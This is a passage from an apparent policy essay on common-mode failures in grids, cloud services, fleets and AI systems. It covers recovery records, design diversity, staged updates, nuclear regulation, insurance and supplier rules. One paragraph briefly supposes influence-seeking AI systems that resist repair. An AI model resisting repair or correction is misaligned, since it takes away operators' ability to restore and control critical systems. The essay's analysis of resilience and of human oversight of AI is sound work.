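A few researchers have estimated what would happen if the whole world lost electricity and the industry that needs it. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues modelled statistically how harvests depend on fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation. They assumed that farmers ration existing stocks during the first year and have none left afterwards. In their model, yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat are 15 to 37 per cent lower in the first year, depending on the crop, and 35 to 48 per cent lower after that. The loss could reach 75 per cent in parts of Europe and the Americas, but is much smaller in most African countries, where farms depend less on industrial inputs.

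These losses would not necessarily cause worldwide starvation. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people eat 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly. Another 36 per cent feeds animals, and only about an eighth of that reaches people as food. The rest goes mostly to fuel and industry. People therefore get about 59 of every 100 calories grown. If harvests fell by 40 per cent and people ate all the remaining crops, they would get 60. *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled* (2016), by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, also concludes that feeding everyone would be technically possible.

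The calculation holds only if food can reach cities without working fuel pumps, refrigeration or payment systems, and if countries with a surplus share it. It also covers whole years, whereas a city can run out of food in weeks. Predictions of mass death are no better supported. The often repeated claim that a year without power would kill 90 per cent of Americans goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman took the figure from a novel. William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic attacks, replied that a rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, but this was a rough judgement and did not come from a model.

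The studies mostly cover solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and attacks that physically damage the grid. A software failure usually leaves the equipment intact, so engineers can often fix it by reinstalling programs. Recovery would take as long as these studies assume only if the failure also destroyed equipment, blocked the repair or kept recurring.

### What past recoveries can show

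Real failures have ended much sooner, apart from those with heavy physical damage.

| Failure | Time to recover | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | About 6 hours | Staff could reach the machines |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | About 14.5 hours | Amazon's other regions |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Up to 15.5 hours | Grids in France and Morocco |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Almost 24 hours | Engineers' access to the servers |
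| Maersk, 2017 | 10 days to reinstall its computers | One server in Ghana |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 10 days for about 99% of installations | Staff who could repair machines by hand |
| Puerto Rico's grid, 2017–18 | About 11 months for the last customers | Crews and supplies from the US mainland |

Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's power, and some people had no mains electricity for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the storm, though they did not separate out those caused by the blackout. Society there did not collapse, which is good evidence that a society can recover from a long outage when help can come from elsewhere.

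The record is much weaker evidence about a failure that leaves no outside help, because in every case in the table the repairers had resources that the failure had not reached. More automation could remove several of these resources at once if the same AI models ran the neighbouring grid, the supply ships and the repair schedule. Also, none of the failed systems resisted repair, whereas the influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would.

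The record is also too short to rule out a rare disaster, like that of the fleet that usually loses no machines but occasionally loses all of them. And a society that suffered an irrecoverable failure might not have survived to record it.

Automation could also make recovery easier. An AI system that can diagnose thousands of sites at once could shorten the 40-day repair in the example to a few days, provided it does not have the fault it is supposed to fix.

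## What reduces the risk, and what does it cost?

A fleet with two designs is much less likely to fail completely than a fleet with one. This can be true even if the second design is less reliable. Suppose design A has a 1 per cent chance per year of a failure that disables every machine of that design, design B has a 2 per cent chance, and the failures are independent. The chance that both designs fail in the same year is then 0.02 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a fleet that uses only design A.

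| | Only A | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the fleet lost | 1% | 1.5% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 1% | 2.98% |
| Chance of losing everything | 1% | 0.02% |

The split fleet is much safer if half the machines can do the job, but if the job needs more than half, failure is about three times as likely as with A alone. The benefit also depends on A and B failing independently. If half of A's failures came from a cause that also disabled B, such as a faulty map that both designs use, the chance of losing the whole fleet would be 0.51 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent.

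An owner who needs most of the fleet to keep working can buy extra machines. To have N working machines after one of k designs fails, the owner needs Nk/(k−1) in total. The table shows the cost of keeping 600 machines working if each design has a 1 per cent chance of failing.

| Designs | Machines to buy | Chance of having fewer than 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.03% |
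| 5 | 750 | 0.1% |

A force that uses several designs needs fewer extra machines, but it must pay for each design's development, spare parts and training. The Pentagon paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter, but ended the programme in 2011 to save the roughly $3 billion needed to finish it. In 2014 an F-35's engine caught fire during take-off in Florida, and the military grounded the whole fleet of about 100 for nearly two weeks. The alternative engine might have kept some of them flying. The grounding cost far less than $3 billion because no F-35 was yet ready for combat, but the same two weeks could be disastrous in a war that depended on F-35s.

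For AI models, a second supplier may add little diversity, as the tests of leading models showed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that a model writing software may share with the model checking it, including training data, ancestry, tools and the method of checking. Changing the vendor deals with only one of the six and part of another. Ghanem recommends adding different kinds of check. Two such checks are programs that apply fixed rules to code and formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification. Neither shares a language model's blind spots for the faults it covers, but both will pass code that correctly follows a mistaken specification.

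Ghanem also proposes a measure of how independent a checker is: the share of the first model's flaws that it misses, divided by the share it misses of flaws from other sources. An independent checker would score 1, while one that missed 30 per cent of the first model's flaws and 10 per cent of the others would score 3. Automated checks can be cheap. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws at an average cost of about $152 per task.

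A gap in the training data is more expensive to fix. Cohen and colleagues prove that closing it can require more data, however many models a developer trains. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a rare type. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 cases, and reducing it to 0.01 per cent about 9,200.

### The case for a single design

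A single design lets engineers find and fix faults faster. If a fault appears once in 10,000 machine-days, it will appear after about 10 days on average in a fleet of 1,000 identical machines, but after about 20 days in a fleet of 500. One patch then fixes every machine. Splitting the fleet between two designs also may not speed up repairs. In the earlier example, 500 teams needed 40 days to repair 10,000 sites. If the sites and teams are split evenly between two designs, only 5,000 sites fail at once, but the 250 teams trained on the failed design still need 40 days to repair them.

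France built most of its 56 nuclear reactors in a few standard series. Using French and American data, Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found in 2015 that repeating a design lowered construction costs. But in late 2021 the operator, EDF, found corrosion cracks in safety pipes at its Civaux plant and began checking similar reactors. By May 2022 it had shut down 12 because of the problem. Nuclear output fell by 23 per cent that year, partly because of maintenance postponed during the pandemic, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in 42 years.

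The corrosion mainly affected the 16 reactors in the two newest series, whose pipes were laid out differently from those in older reactors. This difference limited the damage, and the similarity of reactors within each series helped EDF repeat the same repair. An owner can get some of both advantages by keeping a few designs, each common enough to be well tested.

### Updating in stages

A supplier that sends an update to a few machines first can stop before a fault reaches the rest. CrowdStrike's bad file crashed computers almost immediately. If the company had first sent it to 1 per cent of them and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for this type of file after the outage.

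A staged rollout catches a fault only if the first machines to receive the update encounter the trigger. Microsoft released its faulty gateway fix over several weeks, but the conditions that exposed the defect arose months later. A small first group is also unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load, on a certain date or when an enemy attacks.

Staging also delays security fixes. Suppose a faulty update and a successful attack would do equal harm. Waiting a day is then worthwhile if it is more likely to reveal a serious fault in the update than to let attackers exploit the unpatched flaw. That will often be true for a routine fix, but probably not when attackers are already using the flaw.

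### Dividing a system into parts

Jones recommends separating backup systems so that they don't share power, control or location. A country can also divide its grid or computer network into regions that can run alone. Quebec's grid is not synchronized with its neighbours' grids and exchanges power with them mainly through converters. It kept running in August 2003, when neighbouring Ontario lost power.

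The same separation can limit how much power a grid can import in an emergency. Texas also runs a separate grid. When extreme cold disabled many of its power stations in February 2021, it could import only about 1,200 MW, and at the worst point operators had to cut off about 20,000 MW of demand. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Grids to the north and east had the same cold weather but could import much more power, and they cut off far fewer customers.

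Separate regions also need more reserves. Suppose demand in each of four regions varies independently with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and reserves are set at three standard deviations of demand. The four regions need 1,200 MW in total if they are separate but only 600 MW if they are connected, because a surge in one region often coincides with a lull in another. The best compromise is to connect the regions in a way that lets operators disconnect them quickly, provided the operators have practised running them separately.

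### Manual work and stocks

When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, staff ran many plants by hand. The BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to show colleagues how. Much of the company's production continued, but the attack still cost it more than £45 million. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS.

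Practising manual work is hard to justify by output alone. Suppose a firm's staff can produce 40 per cent of normal output by hand if they practise one day a month, and 10 per cent if they never practise. The firm loses 0.6 of a day's output each practice day, or 7.2 days' output a year. In a ten-day outage, the practice saves three days' output, so the firm would need more than two such outages a year to break even. A hospital or waterworks has a much stronger reason to practise, because the first 40 per cent of its output may keep people alive. Simulators can also reduce the output lost to practice.

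Stocks give staff time to repair the system, and they matter most for equipment that is slow to replace. A council that advises the US government on infrastructure reported in 2024 that large power transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive. American utilities have had an agreement to share spare transformers since 2006. Sharing saves money when failures are separate, but if one cause destroys transformers at many utilities, they all need the same few spares. Spare computers help only if the shared cause cannot reach them. A company can protect a copy of its data by keeping it offline, as Maersk's server in Ghana happened to be.

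### What the nuclear regulator requires

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed rules on common-mode failure in software. In 1993 it required anyone proposing digital safety controls to consider, for each accident in the plant's safety analysis, what would happen if a shared defect disabled those controls. If the defect could disable a safety function, the plant needed another means of protection that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. The plant also needed independent displays and controls in the main control room so that operators could act by hand.

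The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076, Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) describes new ways software can fail. For example, a processor can lock up without warning, or run out of time before it has processed every safety function. The committee's main defence is to keep the plant's safety divisions independent, with manual backups that do not rely on software.

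The 1993 policy required the second means of protection even if the failure would add very little risk. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, argued on behalf of the NRC's staff that digital design and risk analysis had matured enough to allow more flexibility. The commissioners agreed in May 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, set out the revised policy, under which an applicant may show that a failure is not risk significant or that measures other than diversity are adequate. A diverse backup is required only if the applicant can show neither.

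Dorman states that there was still too little experience to estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure, so the staff would not accept a calculation that relied on good design to make such failures rare in the most important safety systems. Applicants can instead assume a pessimistic probability and calculate how much it raises the risk to the plant.

Suppose a plant needs a safety system once in 100 years, the system fails at most one time in 1,000, and the operators fail to act by hand one time in 20. The added risk of damage to the reactor core is

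0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005 per year

or one in two million. NRC guidance treats an increase below one in a million per year as very small. If the operators had no manual controls, the increase would be one in 100,000, and the guidance would not normally allow anything higher.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted the requirement for manual controls to depend on risk too. The regulator's staff refused because, without manual controls, operators could not perform critical functions, such as removing heat from the core, if a common cause disabled the digital system. But the commissioners let applicants propose a different approach if the plant's design has "a commensurate level of safety".

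A strict rule can also harm safety if it discourages better equipment. Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence (2022), in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, list slow licensing among the barriers to digital controls in nuclear plants. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, expect digital systems to be significantly more reliable, but still consider common-cause failures hard to assess. The 2023 change responds sensibly to both problems, as long as the assumed probability really is pessimistic.

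Other industries would find the method harder to copy. Nuclear engineers can analyse a defined list of accidents and can usually make a plant safer by shutting down the reactor. But armies and power grids face opponents and events that no list covers, and shutting them down may itself be disastrous. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI in critical infrastructure copes poorly with crises unlike those it was trained for. They recommend limiting its autonomy, with one of four levels of human oversight chosen according to the task and the consequences of failure.

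### Testing the loss of a supplier

A stress test can reveal dependencies that an inventory misses. Netflix regularly practises moving its traffic out of an entire Amazon region. Amazon's DynamoDB service failed in Northern Virginia in September 2015 and again ten years later. Netflix reported only a brief disruption from the first failure. Its protection depended on paying for enough capacity in other regions, and the approach would not work if every customer tried to move to the same region at once.

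Regulators' tests have often been too narrow to cover common-mode failure. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack on their core databases, and had 28 of them carry out a recovery. The exercise tested whether each bank could restore its own systems, but a test of common-mode failure should also assume that the banks lose the same supplier and compete for the same repair staff.

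A test also needs a standard for passing. PCAST, the council that advises the US president on science and technology, proposed setting minimum levels of delivery for essential services. For example, a water company might have to supply half its normal volume for a week without its cloud provider. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for similar stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, to check that one component's failure does not spread.

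### Why firms and insurers leave a gap

A firm pays the full cost of its protection but bears only part of the loss from an outage. Suppose an outage has a 2 per cent chance per year and would cost the firm $10 million and everyone else $90 million. A measure that halves the chance would cost the firm $300,000 a year but save it only $100,000 a year on average. The firm therefore declines, although the measure would save society as a whole an average of $1 million a year.

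Contracts can widen this gap. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. Firms may also suffer less when they fail together. If one bank's app stops working, customers may move to another bank, but they have less reason to leave if every bank's app is down. Each firm can therefore have good reason to choose the same supplier as its competitors.

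Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage, because firms and countries that handle AI accidents well will keep more of AI's benefits. This argument is more convincing for frequent accidents than for rare ones, as with competition between users of AI models.

Insurance could give firms a reason to reduce the risk, since an insurer can charge careless customers more. But correlated losses are very expensive to insure. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, they total $10 million in an average year, and $20 million covers them in more than 99.8 per cent of years. If one cause hits all the firms at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion available to pay the claims. If keeping that money available costs 8 per cent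 a year, it adds about $80 million to the premiums.

Insurers therefore often cap their payments for cyber losses or exclude widespread failures such as power or internet outages. Many policies also pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10 to 20 per cent.

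NotPetya led to stricter insurance exclusions. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for its losses, but its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply. Lloyd's of London had already told its insurers that cyber policies issued or renewed from March 2023 must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A country would most need insurance against these attacks. Governments could cover the largest losses, but unless they also required precautions, firms would have even less reason to pay for protection.

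### Rules for shared suppliers

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how to leave those that support critical functions. Before signing a contract for such a function, firms must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

In November 2025 EU supervisors named the first 19 suppliers they consider critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and fine them for withholding information. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. Such an order would be hard to carry out safely because many firms would have to switch suppliers at once. The law does not limit how many banks may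 depend on one supplier. The list did not include Cloudflare, whose software crashed on the day the list came out, or any company that mainly sells AI models.

American proposals cover more of the AI industry but are not binding. The advocacy group ARI (2026) thinks existing rules do not manage sector-wide risks, so it wants the government to designate AI infrastructure as a critical sector. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations, including stronger basic cybersecurity for industrial equipment. The coalition represents industrial cybersecurity companies, so it has a financial interest in that recommendation.

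*Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) proposes standards for redundancy and recovery in AI, along with a "kill-switch" under human control. It points out that telecommunications became much more reliable when several networks replaced a monopoly. A kill-switch that stops every AI system at once could itself cause a common-mode failure if someone used it by mistake or an enemy gained control of it. Separate switches for separate systems would be safer, but slower to use in an emergency that affected them all.

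In their December 2026 Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues want governments and businesses to apply established resilience practices to AI in critical infrastructure now, while companies are still building it and have money to invest. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They warn that later repairs may be prohibitively expensive, and that fewer people will be left to intervene as AI replaces workers. The case for acting early is strongest for physical features such as manual valves and separate networks, which are hard to add to a finished plant. It is weaker for long contracts with a second AI supplier, because the best models change within months and a backup chosen today may soon be too poor to use.
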